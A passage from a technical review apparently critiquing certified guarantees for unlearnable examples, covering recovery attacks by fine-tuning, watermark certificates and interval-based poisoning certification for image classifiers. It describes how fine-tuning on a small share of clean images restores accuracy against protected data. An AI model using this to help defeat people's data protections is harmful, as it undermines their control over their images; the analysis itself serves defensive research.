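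The pattern fails for surrogates trained at 0.15. On CIFAR-100, such a surrogate has a bound of 1.85% at $\sigma=0.10$ but only about 1.2% at the matching level. (The printed bound there is 1.61% at a radius of 0.001 and 1.18% at 0.005. A bound cannot fall as the radius grows, so 1.61 is probably a misprint for 1.16.)

Training noise makes little difference once the smoothing noise is much larger than it. At $\sigma=0.8$ and a radius of 0.8, the CIFAR-10 surrogates trained with noise of 0.15, 0.20 and 0.25 have bounds of 12.70, 12.74 and 12.87%. Comparisons at $\sigma=0.8$ are therefore a poor test of surrogate training. A defender would learn more by certifying at the noise level used in training, but that level is currently 0.25 or less, so the radius would be small.

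### Ways to a larger set

A larger set needs a surrogate that tolerates heavier noise. Wang and colleagues suggest using a separate noise level for each layer, which could help to train such a surrogate. If a few sensitive layers prevent training from converging at a noise level of 0.3, the defender could keep the noise low in those layers and raise it elsewhere.

They also propose worst-case perturbation of the parameters. Instead of adding random noise before each update, the defender would look for the small change to the weights that raises the loss most and train the surrogate to withstand it:

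$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|v\|\le\rho}\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\,\mathcal L\big(f_{\theta+v}(x+\delta),\,y\big),$$

where $\rho$ is the largest change allowed. Random noise in millions of dimensions rarely points in the most damaging direction, so this would strengthen the surrogate where random training leaves it weak. But the certificate still uses Gaussian noise, and the results on matching suggest that surrogates do best under the kind of noise they trained with. A surrogate hardened against worst-case changes might tolerate heavier Gaussian noise, or it might only tolerate small, carefully aimed changes.

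A defender can also enlarge the set by using several surrogates. Suppose there are $m$ of them, with parameters $\hat\theta_1,\dots,\hat\theta_m$. The defender certifies each at confidence $1-\alpha/m$, with the same guarantee level and radius, and reports the largest bound, $B=\max_j b_j$. The probability that any of the $m$ bounds is too low is at most $m\cdot\alpha/m=\alpha$. With confidence $1-\alpha$, therefore,

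$$\Pr_\epsilon\big[A(\hat\theta_j+v+\epsilon)\le B\big]\ \ge\ q\qquad\text{for every } j \text{ and every } \|v\|\le\eta.$$

The combined set consists of the Gaussians around all $m$ surrogates. The guarantee also holds if someone picks the surrogate at random before drawing the noise. The surrogates can have different architectures, because each certificate applies within its own parameter space and only the accuracies are compared. For the ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 above, the bounds at a radius of 0.30 are 13.20% and 13.23%, so the combined bound is 13.23%. Each bound is the highest of 1,000 scores and fails about 0.14% of the time at this radius, so the defender can split $\alpha=0.01$ between them without taking more draws.

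Using more surrogates requires a stricter confidence level for each, which reduces the radius. With ten surrogates and 1,000 draws each, the largest radius falls from $1.32\sigma$ to $1.18\sigma$. Restoring it to $1.32\sigma$ takes 1,500 draws per surrogate, because the number needed grows in proportion to $\ln(m/\alpha)$. On CIFAR-10, training and certifying ten offline surrogates this way would take about 37 GPU-hours, slightly less than producing one online surrogate at $\sigma'=0.25$.

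A defender who fixes the list of surrogates in advance and publishes only the largest bound does not need to split $\alpha$. Let $j^*$ be the surrogate with the highest true quantile. The reported maximum is at least $b_{j^*}$, so it can be too low only if $b_{j^*}$ is too low, which happens with probability at most $\alpha$. The defender still needs the split to publish the individual bounds together or to drop surrogates after seeing their results.

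The combined set consists of separate regions and does not cover the space between them. Its value depends on which surrogates the defender includes. Ten networks that differ only in their random seeds add less variety than networks trained in different ways, and pretrained networks are an obvious addition. Wang, Ni and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on EMN-protected CIFAR-10, and its clean accuracy was 18.47%. With the first two of its four blocks frozen at pretrained values, accuracy was 64.93%, compared with 90.54% on unprotected data.

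An attacker who freezes those blocks leaves their weights exactly as published, so the defender can treat those weights as constants and add noise only to the others. Theorem 1 then applies unchanged to the remaining parameters. If the noise is small enough that the noisy copies still work, such a surrogate would probably raise the combined bound far above 13%, since its own accuracy is already near 65%.

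## Testing whether the set contains the models attackers build

Adding surrogates enlarges the set, but the bound is useful to a defender only if attackers' classifiers resemble draws from one of the set's Gaussians. Wang and colleagues examined this by comparing independent training runs. They also searched for accurate classifiers close to ones trained on protected data.

### Ten training runs

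Wang and colleagues trained ten ResNet-18 classifiers on PUE-protected CIFAR-10, each with different starting weights, image order and random image transformations. They plotted the weights of ten layers and found similar distributions in all ten runs. The weight-by-weight differences between runs had a mean of $-4.92\times10^{-6}$ and a standard deviation of 0.01.

They compared this with a set that has $\sigma=0.25$ and $\eta=1.0$. They write that such a set has plenty of probability within 0.5 of each of the surrogate's weights, a range far wider than 0.01. They conclude that the set can cover classifiers from separate training runs, and that a certificate therefore covers attackers who use standard training procedures.

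Most of this evidence has no bearing on distance. The vectors $(0.4, -1.0, 2.0)$ and $(2.0, 0.4, -1.0)$ contain the same three numbers, so their distributions are identical, but they are 3.7 apart. A mean difference near zero shows only that positive and negative differences cancel. The standard deviation is the informative figure, because it gives the typical distance between two runs when all the weights count at once:

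$$\sqrt{11{,}000{,}000}\times 0.01\approx 33.$$

Wang and colleagues do not make this calculation, but it follows from their figures. They rounded the standard deviation to one digit, so the distance could be anywhere from 17 to 50. The same arithmetic gives the distances for random draws:

| Pair of parameter vectors | Typical difference per weight | Distance over 11 million weights |
|---|---|---|
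| Two of the ten trained classifiers | 0.01 | 33 |
| A draw and its centre, $\sigma=0.25$ | 0.25 | 829 |
| Two draws, $\sigma=0.25$ | 0.35 | 1,173 |
| Two draws, $\sigma=0.8$ | 1.13 | 3,752 |

At the lower noise level, typical independent draws from the set would be about 1,173 apart. The ten classifiers are about 35 times closer together, so the test counts against the conclusion that Wang and colleagues drew from it.

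This result doesn't depend on where the surrogate is, because they compared the runs only with each other. The surrogate could be much farther than 33 from the runs, since it was trained with heavy noise on its weights and without random image transformations, whereas the ten classifiers were trained in the ordinary way.

When $\sigma=0.25$, a typical draw has about 500,000 of its 11 million weights outside the range of 0.5. The range is two standard deviations, so any one weight stays within it 95.45% of the time, and the probability that all of them do is $0.9545^{11{,}000{,}000}$, or about 1 in $10^{222{,}000}$. With 1,000 draws at this $\sigma$, the procedure abstains once the radius exceeds 0.33, so Wang and colleagues could not have certified the set in their example.

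### Why separate runs end up apart

Whether 33 is a large distance depends on the size of the weights. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, trained several networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights. They found that the resulting parameter vectors were "essentially orthogonal", meaning nearly at right angles, as unrelated vectors in so many dimensions would be.

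If the weight vectors of the ten ResNet-18 classifiers are also at right angles to each other, a distance of 33 implies that each vector is about 23 long, with a typical weight of about 0.007. The difference of 0.01 per weight is then small because the weights are small, and the runs are as far apart as unrelated vectors of that length. This assumes that training on protected images produces the same geometry as training on the unaltered images that Fort and colleagues used.

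They also tried to imitate independent training runs by fitting Gaussians to the weights from the last stretch of one run and sampling new networks from them. The sampled networks made predictions much like those of the original run and did not reach the functions that other runs had learned. These Gaussians were narrower in some directions than in others, whereas the noise in a certificate is equal in every direction. Still, the experiment gives little reason to expect that adding noise to one surrogate will produce models like those other people train.

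Even an attacker who knew the defender's starting weights would probably reach a different solution. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, trained pairs of ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 from the same starting weights, with the same images in the same order. A tiny change to one network at the very start of training, even to a single weight, was enough to lead the two networks to different solutions, with a rise in the loss on the straight line between their weights. The same change had much less effect when made after 0.5% of training.

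Some of this separation could have come only from the order of the neurons, which can change without changing the function a network computes. Kwok and colleagues reordered the neurons to match the two networks as closely as they could, but the rise in the loss remained. They concluded that the networks had probably learned different functions. Networks that started from pretrained weights were far more stable, so a defender has a better chance of predicting the parameters that attackers will get by fine-tuning a public model.

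A Gaussian that fits the ten runs better would need a $\sigma$ of about 0.007 for two draws to be 33 apart. If the runs are at right angles to one another, their average shrinks towards zero as the number of runs grows, so the best centre is close to the zero vector and not to any trained classifier. Draws from such a Gaussian would resemble untrained networks. Trained classifiers would be extremely rare among the draws, so a certificate built on this Gaussian would give a bound near 10%.

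*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) estimates how likely randomly drawn starting weights are to behave almost identically to a given trained network. Scherlis and Belrose started from the trained network's weights and moved outwards in many directions until its behaviour changed noticeably. They then used these distances to estimate the probability that a random draw would land within that region. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the probability was about 1 in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$. For a CIFAR-10 classifier with 3.4 million parameters, the exponent was also in the millions. The method tends to underestimate these probabilities, but the true values would have to be larger by millions of orders of magnitude to make such a draw plausible.

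### What a non-zero probability is worth

Wang and colleagues respond to the objection that real classifiers fall outside the set. They argue that every trained classifier has a non-zero probability of being included, and that a larger $\eta$ raises this probability for classifiers far from the surrogate.

Both statements are true, but the probabilities are too small to help. Take a ball of radius $r$, meaning all parameter vectors within distance $r$ of some point. A Gaussian gives a ball the most probability when the two have the same centre, and a standard inequality limits even that probability. For $r$ smaller than $\sigma\sqrt d$,

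$$\Pr[\|\epsilon\|\le r]\ \le\ \left(x\,e^{1-x}\right)^{d/2},\qquad x=\frac{r^2}{\sigma^2 d}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of parameters, and $x$ is the ratio of the squared radius to the squared distance that a draw typically travels. For $r=33$ and $\sigma=0.25$, $x$ is about 0.0016, and the probability is at most about 1 in $10^{13{,}000{,}000}$.

This limit applies to a ball around any of the ten trained classifiers and to every Gaussian in the set, whatever the value of $\eta$. Even if a defender centred a Gaussian on the trained classifier, the draws would fall outside the ball around it, because noise of 0.25 on every weight puts them 829 units away.

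When $q=0.9$, up to a tenth of the draws may exceed the bound, and this region's probability is well below a tenth. The certified bound would therefore stay the same even if every classifier within 33 units of the ten runs were perfect.

Ordinary training on PUE data does not produce accurate classifiers. The ResNet-18 classifiers that Wang and colleagues tested scored under 12%, below the bound of about 14% for the PUE surrogate at its largest radius. These measurements are useful evidence that the protection works against ordinary training, but that evidence does not depend on the certificate. Adversarial training defeats the protection, so at least one standard method produces classifiers that the bound does not apply to.

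### Searching near a poisoned classifier

So far the attacker has trained without considering the certificate. The recovery attacker instead searches for a better classifier near a poisoned one, meaning one trained on protected data. Wang and colleagues did this with projected gradient descent, which takes ordinary training steps on clean images and pulls the parameters back whenever they move more than a fixed distance from the starting point.

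In their first demonstration, they attacked a ResNet-18 trained on images protected with EMN. Fine-tuning it on 5% to 10% of the clean CIFAR-10 training images (2,500 to 5,000 images) raised its accuracy from around 10% to nearly 80%.

They then ran the attack on the surrogates they had certified and on classifiers they trained on the protected data in the usual way. They attacked each classifier twice, once with a fifth of the clean training images and once with the clean test images themselves. The second attack estimates the best accuracy achievable within the cap.

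| CIFAR-10 classifier | Before the attack | After fine-tuning on a fifth of the clean training images | After fine-tuning on the test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMN surrogate | under 15% | near 60% | over 85% |
| PUE surrogate | 10.68% | 12.98% | 15.31% |
| Ordinary classifier, EMN data | 11.89% | 78.55% | 100% |
| Ordinary classifier, PUE data | 11.62% | 72.37% | 99.55% |

The last column is the right one for checking a certificate, because the certificate's bound also concerns accuracy on that test set. The score of 99.55% shows that a classifier within the cap can be nearly perfect on that set. An attacker would gain nothing from such a classifier, since memorising the answers to one test does not help with new images.

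The distances in parameter space are short. The attack on the EMN surrogate capped the distance at values up to 2.0. For the ordinary classifiers, most of the accuracy returned within 1.0, the largest radius that Wang and colleagues certified. A move of 1.0 spread evenly over 11 million weights changes each weight by 0.0003. It is about 4% of the parameter vector's length if that length is about 23.

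PUE makes recovery somewhat harder than EMN does. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary classifier trained on PUE data ended six points lower than the one trained on EMN data. On CIFAR-100, it recovered to 32.19%, compared with 43.01% for EMN. One-pixel shortcuts resisted fine-tuning on clean training images better than PUE did, but their best-case accuracy rose faster as the cap grew.

The two PUE rows matter more for the certificate. Both classifiers learned from PUE data, but the search raised the surrogate's accuracy to 15.31% and the other classifier's to 99.55%, so the data alone cannot explain the difference. The surrogate was trained under noise that would disrupt any delicate arrangement of weights, so small changes to its weights have little effect, whether they are random or chosen to raise accuracy. The CIFAR-100 results fit this explanation. The best accuracy near the PUE surrogate was 1.40%,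 compared with 13.69% near the EMN surrogate, which was not trained under such noise.

Attackers have no reason to train under heavy weight noise. A defender who tested recovery only on the PUE surrogate would conclude that fine-tuning hardly works, even though it works well on the classifiers attackers are likely to have.

These figures overstate the practical threat from the attack. Huang and colleagues found that a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on the same share of clean images reaches about 84%, so an attacker with that many images would normally do better to train a new model, unless the weights have to stay near their starting point.

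### How random draws miss good classifiers nearby

The certified bound for the EMN surrogate is about 14% at a radius of 1.0, and a search finds classifiers with accuracy above 85% within a radius of 2.0. Both results can be correct, because accurate classifiers can fill a region around the centre and still almost never appear in a random draw.

The inequality for balls implies that, with 11 million parameters and $\sigma=0.25$, the probability that a draw lands within one unit of its centre is less than 1 in $10^{29{,}000{,}000}$. Even if every classifier in that ball had 100% accuracy, a defender would never see one among a billion noisy copies. The ball would therefore have practically no effect on the bound, much as a single perfect point had none in the one-parameter example.

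Unlike a random draw, a search can choose the direction in which it moves the weights. Suppose moving one unit in a particular direction restores most of the accuracy. Gradient descent can find such a direction by using the clean images to compute which way to move each weight to lower the loss. A random draw with $\sigma=0.25$ typically moves only 0.25 units along that line, half of the time the wrong way. About one draw in 32,000 moves a full unit in the right direction, but it also moves 829 units in other directions, which is likely to undo the benefit.

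The gap between drawing models at random and searching for them varies between networks. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added Gaussian noise to the weights of language models and counted how often the result did better at a given task. Around small models, improvements were so rare that finding one took a search method such as gradient descent. Around large pretrained models, they were common enough to find by guessing. In one test on a model with 7 billion parameters, Gan and Isola scored 5,000 random versions, kept the best ones and combined their answers by majority vote. The result was competitive with standard reinforcement-learning methods.

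If improved classifiers were that common around a surrogate, they would show up among 1,000 noisy copies and raise the bound. The certificate would then reflect more of what an attacker could find. The recovery attacks suggest that improved classifiers are rarer than that around the ResNet-18 classifiers here, at least at the noise levels used for certification. However, Gan and Isola measured the frequency of improvements using noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, which is 250 times smaller than the lower of Wang and colleagues' two main settings.

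The explanation for the language-model results is also in dispute. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) reproduced the gains, then obtained similar ones by freezing the weights and adding a random bias to the model's output scores. On most reasoning tasks, this matched or beat changing all the weights. They attribute the gains to varied outputs, selection and voting, which do not require many better models nearby. Successful guessing is therefore weak evidence about how many accurate neighbours a network has.

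Choosing the best of many guesses is a form of search, which the certificate does not cover. An attacker with enough clean labelled images to tell which of 50 guesses is best can keep that one. With $q=0.9$, the guaranteed probability that 50 independent draws all stay under the bound is only $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%. The true probability may be higher, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

### The bound does not limit recovery attacks

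In their introduction, Wang and colleagues describe the certified threshold as "an upper bound of clean accuracy when facing the recovery attack". The theorem does not support this, because it covers parameters drawn at random, and a recovery attacker picks them for their accuracy.

The paper's own EMN surrogate is a counterexample. Before any fine-tuning, its accuracy of 14.68% exceeds all its certified bounds at $\sigma=0.8$, and fine-tuning it on 20% of the clean training images raises its accuracy to near 60%.

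For the PUE surrogate, the search reached only 15.31%, close to the certified bounds, and Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the certificate is tight. But the theorem doesn't require the two figures to agree. The bound describes classifiers hundreds of units from the centre, while the search covers a small ball around it. The most likely reason for the match is that noise training produced a surrogate whose accuracy changes little in either region. Another search might also find a more accurate classifier in the ball, because 15.31% is only the best result so far, not an upper bound.

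A limit on recovery attacks would have to hold at every point within the attacker's cap, which requires a different kind of certified set.

### The public claim and a correct wording

CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, presented the method to the public in *New research could block AI learning from your online content* (2025). The release describes a mathematical guarantee that the protection holds "even against adaptive attacks or retraining attempts". Derui Wang, the paper's first author, says in the release that it is possible to guarantee that unauthorised models "can't learn from the content beyond a certain threshold".

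Neither claim matches the theorem. An adaptive attacker chooses parameters after looking at how well they work, as the recovery attacker does, and the proof excludes this. Nobody has shown that retraining produces parameters distributed like the Gaussians in the set, and the ten-run test suggests that it does not. The wording may come from Wang and colleagues' problem statement, which lists retraining, transfer learning, fine-tuning and recovery attacks as situations where their setting arises.

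CSIRO also suggested that social media users could apply the protection to prevent deepfakes. The published certificates bound the accuracy of classifiers, and a program that generates faces is not a classifier. Wang and colleagues note that the theorem applies to any score that depends only on a model's parameters. Beyond images, they tried it on a small text classifier, with an accuracy of 52% at radius 0 and a certified bound of 61% at radius 1, but they did not certify an image generator. The release also describes the method as still theoretical, with results from a controlled laboratory setting.

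In the conference slides, Wang and colleagues describe a bound that holds with high probability "for pirate classifiers under some constraints", a qualification that the press release left out. They also list a larger certified set among the improvements still to be made.

Certificates for image classifiers have a similar problem. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that people hear "certified" as "secure", although such a certificate proves only that small changes to an input will not change its label, which may already be wrong. For example, a classifier that gives every image the same label with the same confidence would be certified for every image, but it would be useless. Cullen and colleagues worry that someone who trusts the guarantee will see no need for other protection. For unlearnable examples, this mistake would be hard to undo, because people might publish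 photographs they would otherwise have kept private, and they cannot alter copies others have already downloaded.

A correct statement has to name the surrogate, the noise, the radius, the test set and the probability. For the PUE surrogate on CIFAR-10, with $\sigma=0.25$ and $\eta=0.25$, the bound without the added constant is 13.80%, and the certificate could read:

> If someone shifts the parameters of this ResNet-18 surrogate by any fixed vector of length 0.25 or less, and then adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.25 to every parameter, then with probability at least 90% the resulting classifier labels at most 13.80% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. We estimated this bound from 1,000 random draws, using a method that gives too low a figure in at most 1% of runs. The bound does not apply to classifiers produced by training, fine-tuning or selection.

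The defender can report the results of actual attacks next to it, labelled as measurements. For PUE on CIFAR-10, the results include 10.62% after ordinary training, 72.37% after a recovery attack with a fifth of the clean training images, and 85.03% after adversarial training on the protected images alone. Other attacks may do better.

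## Parameter sets that are guaranteed at every point

A limit on recovery attacks has to be pointwise, meaning it must hold for every parameter vector in the set, however improbable. Researchers have built several sets with such a guarantee, mostly to protect models against theft or tampered training data. Each relies on knowledge or control that a defender of published photographs lacks.

### Watermarks that survive any small change

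The watermark certificate of Bansal and colleagues uses the same smoothing argument as Theorem 1, but it covers a thief who looks for the worst possible change to the stolen parameters. Let $\theta$ be the owner's parameters and $h_p$ the $p$ quantile of the noisy copies' accuracy on the trigger images. For every change $v$ shorter than $\eta$,

$$h_{0.5}(\theta+v)\ \ge\ h_{p}(\theta),\qquad p=\Phi(-\eta/\sigma).$$

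The left side is the median score of the altered model, and the right side is a low quantile that the owner can estimate in advance.

The guarantee is pointwise because the verifier adds fresh noise after the thief chooses $v$, then tests ownership using the median score, which is the quantity the theorem limits. It holds even if the thief searched for a long time with full knowledge of the method. With unlearnable examples, nobody adds noise to an unauthorised classifier before using it, so a limit on its smoothed accuracy does not limit its plain accuracy.

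The two scores can differ widely, as Bansal and colleagues' own results show. After 50 epochs (passes through the data) of fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 at a low learning rate, the smoothed score on the trigger images was still 100%, while the plain score was 9.40%. A retraining attack instead brought the smoothed score to zero in 32 seconds and left the plain score at 100%.

The table gives the certified trigger accuracy for CIFAR-10, using images with superimposed text as triggers:

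| Noise $\sigma$ | Test accuracy | $\eta=0.6$ | $\eta=0.8$ | $\eta=1.0$ | $\eta=1.2$ | $\eta=1.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 86.00% | 100% | 93% | 51% | 5% | 0% |
| 1.1 | 84.56% | 100% | 97% | 63% | 13% | 0% |
| 1.2 | 84.18% | 100% | 100% | 98% | 74% | 24% |

A model with an ordinary watermark scored 89.3% on the test images, so the larger radius lowers accuracy by three to five points. Training with the watermark also takes about twice as long, and it failed at $\sigma=1.5$ with the same settings. The verifier also needs the suspect model's parameters, so this test does not work on a model that the thief offers only through an online service.

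A thief can easily move a stolen model's parameters outside the certified ball by fine-tuning. Fine-tuning moved the parameters by 2.85 in the first epoch at the low learning rate, and by 19.93 at a rate ten times higher. Bansal and colleagues argue that a radius above 1.8 would be meaningless, because a search within that distance can reduce the model's accuracy to 8.4%, and a model that inaccurate is not worth protecting. But a larger ball would also contain useful stolen models, since some of the fine-tuning attacks they tested raised the test accuracy.

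### Intervals that contain every reachable model

A watermark certificate starts from a distance in parameter space and is unrelated to training. One can also start from the training data and work out which parameters training could produce. This approach comes from research on data poisoning, where an adversary tampers with the training data to harm the resulting model. Here the person who trains the model wants the guarantee.

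Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, put a lower and an upper limit on every parameter. Let $\mathcal T(D)$ be all the datasets that the poisoner could make from the original data $D$, and let $M(\tilde D)$ be the parameters that training produces from a dataset $\tilde D$. The limits $\theta^L$ and $\theta^U$ form a valid parameter-space bound if

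$$\theta^L\ \le\ M(\tilde D)\ \le\ \theta^U\qquad\text{for every }\tilde D\in\mathcal T(D),$$

where the inequalities apply to each parameter separately. Geometrically, the limits define a box that contains every reachable parameter vector, and usually many unreachable ones.

Their Theorem 3.2 turns the box into a certificate. For any score $J$ that depends on the parameters,

$$\max_{\tilde D\in\mathcal T(D)}J\big(M(\tilde D)\big)\ \le\ \max_{\theta\in[\theta^L,\,\theta^U]}J(\theta).$$

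The inequality holds because the dataset with the highest score produces parameters that lie in the box, so the maximum over the box is at least as high. If $J$ is clean accuracy, the right side is the kind of bound the defender wants, and it is deterministic.

To compute the box, Sosnin and colleagues run ordinary training and track the limits alongside it:

1. Set both limits equal to the starting weights, so that the box is a single point.
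2. For the next batch of data, find a lower and an upper limit on the average gradient, allowing for every permitted change to the batch and every parameter vector in the current box.
3. Subtract the learning rate times the highest gradient from $\theta^L$, and the learning rate times the lowest gradient from $\theta^U$.
4. Repeat until training ends.

If the box contains all reachable parameters before a step, it still contains them afterwards, so the final box is valid by induction. Step 2 is the difficult one because finding the exact limits for a neural network is intractable. Sosnin and colleagues use interval arithmetic, which passes a lower and an upper value through each operation in the network, and a tighter method based on straight-line limits. Both methods may make the box too large but never too small. To check a test image, they compute a range of scores for each class. The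 label is certain if one class's lowest score is above every other class's highest score.

*FullCert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) uses the same kind of box for a poisoner who can change each pixel of every training image by a small, limited amount. It also covers an adversary who changes the test image. All inputs are therefore intervals, and each training step updates a set of models instead of one. The final guarantee is deterministic, as in the work of Sosnin and colleagues.

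### One training step by hand

Suppose a classifier has two parameters, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, and gives an input $(x_1,x_2)$ the score $\theta_1x_1+\theta_2x_2$. It predicts label 1 when the score is positive and label 0 when it is negative. Training uses the logistic loss, whose gradient is $(p-y)(x_1,x_2)$, where $y$ is the true label and $p=1/(1+e^{-\text{score}})$ is the predicted probability of label 1. Both parameters start at 0, so $p=0.5$ for every input.

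The batch has $b=4$ examples, and the poisoner may replace any one of them ($k=1$) with anything. Because the replacement's gradient could be arbitrarily large, there would be no finite box without clipping. The trainer therefore clips each entry of the gradient to between $-\kappa$ and $\kappa$, with $\kappa=1$.

| Example | Input | Label | Gradient | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | 1 | (−1.5, −0.5) | (−1.0, −0.5) |
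| B | (1, 2) | 1 | (−0.5, −1.0) | (−0.5, −1.0) |
| C | (−1, 1) | 0 | (−0.5, 0.5) | (−0.5, 0.5) |
| D | (−1.6, −0.4) | 0 | (−0.8, −0.2) | (−0.8, −0.2) |

Without poisoning, the average gradient is $(-0.7,-0.3)$. With a learning rate of $\lambda=0.4$, the parameters move to $(0.28,\ 0.12)$.

To raise the average gradient of $\theta_1$ as far as possible, the poisoner replaces A, which has the lowest gradient, with an example whose clipped gradient is 1. The average becomes $(-0.5-0.5-0.8+1)/4=-0.2$. To lower it as far as possible, the poisoner replaces B or C with an example whose clipped gradient is −1, which gives $(-1.0-0.5-0.8-1)/4=-0.825$. After the step, $\theta_1$ lies between $0.4\times0.2=0.08$ and $0.4\times0.825=0.33$. The same calculation puts $\theta_2$ between −0.08 and 0.27.

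The trainer can now certify individual predictions. For the input $(2,1)$, the lowest score in the box is $2\times0.08-0.08=0.08$, so the label is 1 whatever the poisoner does. For $(1,2)$, the lowest score is −0.08, so the trainer cannot certify the label. The poisoner can change this label by replacing B with the input $(2,2)$, labeled 0.

The method can also fail to certify a prediction that is safe. For the input $(5,6)$ the lowest score in the box is −0.08, but no single replacement can bring the score below 0.17. The lowest score occurs at the corner $(0.08,-0.08)$. To reach that corner, the poisoner would have to replace both A, to minimise $\theta_1$, and B, to minimise $\theta_2$, but only one replacement is allowed. Sosnin and colleagues accept this looseness because treating each parameter separately keeps the calculation fast.

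In the second step, even the untouched examples have uncertain gradients, because these depend on where the parameters are in the box. The first entry of example B's gradient was exactly −0.5 and now lies between about −0.52 and −0.30. The box therefore widens because of both the new replacements and the uncertainty left by earlier ones.

### How the guarantee weakens

The replacements alone widen the range of each parameter by at least $2\lambda k\kappa/b$ per step. In the example this is 0.2, so after ten steps each range is at least 2 wide. The box never narrows, even where real training would bring the poisoned and clean runs back together, because the algorithm adds the uncertainty in the gradient to the existing width at every step. Sosnin and colleagues get better results from larger batches because, with the same number of poisoned examples, doubling the batch halves this minimum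 growth.

Their experiments match this. For models predicting household electricity use, the guarantees weakened as the poisoner could change more examples or change each one further. Wider and deeper networks also had weaker guarantees, and a higher learning rate made the guarantees deteriorate faster. Flipping labels is especially damaging in classification. In a small two-class problem, flipping the labels of 5 examples gave a box about as wide as slightly changing the inputs of 200.

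On retinal scans, they fine-tuned only the dense layer of a small network, in batches of 6,000. The certified accuracy fell below that of the model before fine-tuning when the poisoner could change about 500 images per batch by up to 0.02 per pixel. When the poisoner could only flip labels, this happened at about 600 images. On MNIST's handwritten digits, they compared their method with Deep Partition Aggregation, which trains many models on separate parts of the data and takes a vote. Deep Partition Aggregation certified at least as much in every setting, but it needed 3,000 models, whereas tracking the box typically takes less than twice as long as ordinary training.

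Sosnin and colleagues note that useful guarantees often need larger batches or fewer epochs than usual, and that problems with many classes are harder than those with two. These limits make it harder to certify a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for many epochs. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) avoids loose bounds by solving the problem exactly, but it requires a lot of computation and works only for small linear models. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) keeps the faster approach and extends it into a single framework that also covers differential privacy and unlearning (the removal of particular training data).

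The 2024 work lists unlearnable examples among the attacks it covers, which is correct for a trainer, who can ask how much harm a protective alteration could do to a model trained in a known way. The defender knows the altered data but not the architecture, the starting weights, the learning rate or the number of steps, and a box for one training procedure does not cover the others.

### Boxes that start from an accuracy requirement

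*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) avoids this dependence on the training procedure. The method starts with a requirement, such as a minimum accuracy on an old task, and searches for the largest box around the trained parameters in which every point meets it. The search enlarges the box while penalising violations of the requirement, and a final interval calculation certifies the result. Anyone who later updates the model moves the new parameters to the nearest point in the box. The requirement then holds whatever data or algorithm produced the update.

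They leave the requirement open, so a defender could replace "accuracy of at least 80%" with "accuracy of at most 15%" and look for a box around the surrogate. The box would be a pointwise certified parameter set for unlearnable examples, and it would cover a recovery attacker who stays inside it. But no one can make an attacker move back into the box, so the defender would again need a reason to believe that the attacker's parameters lie there.

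The shape of the box is another obstacle. A recovery attacker with a Euclidean cap of 1.0 may change a single weight by the full 1.0, so the box must allow every weight to move that far in either direction. With 11 million weights, its corners are about 3,300 units from the centre. The box therefore contains many classifiers that the attacker cannot reach, and the bound has to hold for them too. If the defender shrinks the box until its corners are 1.0 from the centre, each weight can move by only 0.0003, and the box covers only a tiny part of the ball the attacker can reach.

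Interval limits also get looser with depth. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues observe that uncertainty in the early layers has a disproportionate effect on the output, so the search may allow those layers to change very little. A bigger box is not always more useful. In one run, the box was still growing after 1,000 iterations, but the boxes that left the most room to learn the next task were found early. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest that the later growth was mostly in the ranges of weights that have little effect on the output.

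No method can validly certify a low pointwise bound for a parameter set that contains a good classifier. The recovery attack reached 99.55% near an ordinary classifier trained on PUE data, so no valid pointwise bound for that neighbourhood can be lower. The attack reached only 15.31% around the PUE surrogate, so a low bound could hold there, but no one has proved one.

### Using reachable sets to bound generalisation

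*Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, 2026) also uses a box of reachable parameters to bound the generalisation gap, the difference between a model's average loss on new data and its loss on the training data. The idea is that if replacing one training example hardly changes the model, the model cannot depend much on the particular examples it has seen.

One method computes a box that contains every parameter vector training could produce after up to $k$ replacements in the training data. It then passes the box through the network to get lower and upper bounds on the loss for each test example. The replacements can change the loss on that example by at most the difference between these bounds. This part of the guarantee is pointwise because it holds for every parameter vector in the box.

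The calculation describes one dataset, whereas the usual theory of generalisation needs an average over all the datasets that could have been drawn. To connect the two, Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker also consider datasets that differ from the observed one and give less weight to those that differ more. Let $U_k$ be a limit on the effect of one further replacement in any dataset that differs in at most $k$ examples. With $N$ training examples and a decay rate $\tau$, their bound is

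$$\text{expected gap}\ \le\ \max_k\big(U_k\,e^{-\tau k}\big)\cdot\exp\!\left(\tau\sqrt{\tfrac N2\ln\tfrac1\alpha}+\tfrac{N\tau^2}{8}\right),$$

with probability at least $1-\alpha$ over the draw of the training data. They suggest $\tau=1/\sqrt N$, which makes the last factor independent of $N$. At 95% confidence it is about 3.9, so the price of moving from one dataset to the average is roughly a factor of four. For 10,000 training examples, the weight falls to about a third after 100 replacements, so boxes for a moderate number of replacements matter most.

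The bound requires a finite limit on the loss for $k=N$, when every example may be different. One box for $k=N$ is enough for a valid result, and boxes for smaller $k$ tighten the bound. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker tested the method on small networks and on classification layers added to larger ones, including language models. Their bounds were orders of magnitude tighter than other provable bounds, but also loosened as depth and training time increased.

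The box for $k=N$ contains the result of training on any dataset of that size, with the architecture, the procedure and the random choices held fixed. Those datasets include the original, unaltered images, so the accuracy limit for the box cannot be low. The box would otherwise seem to suit a defender, at least for one procedure.

### Barriers between safe and unsafe parameters

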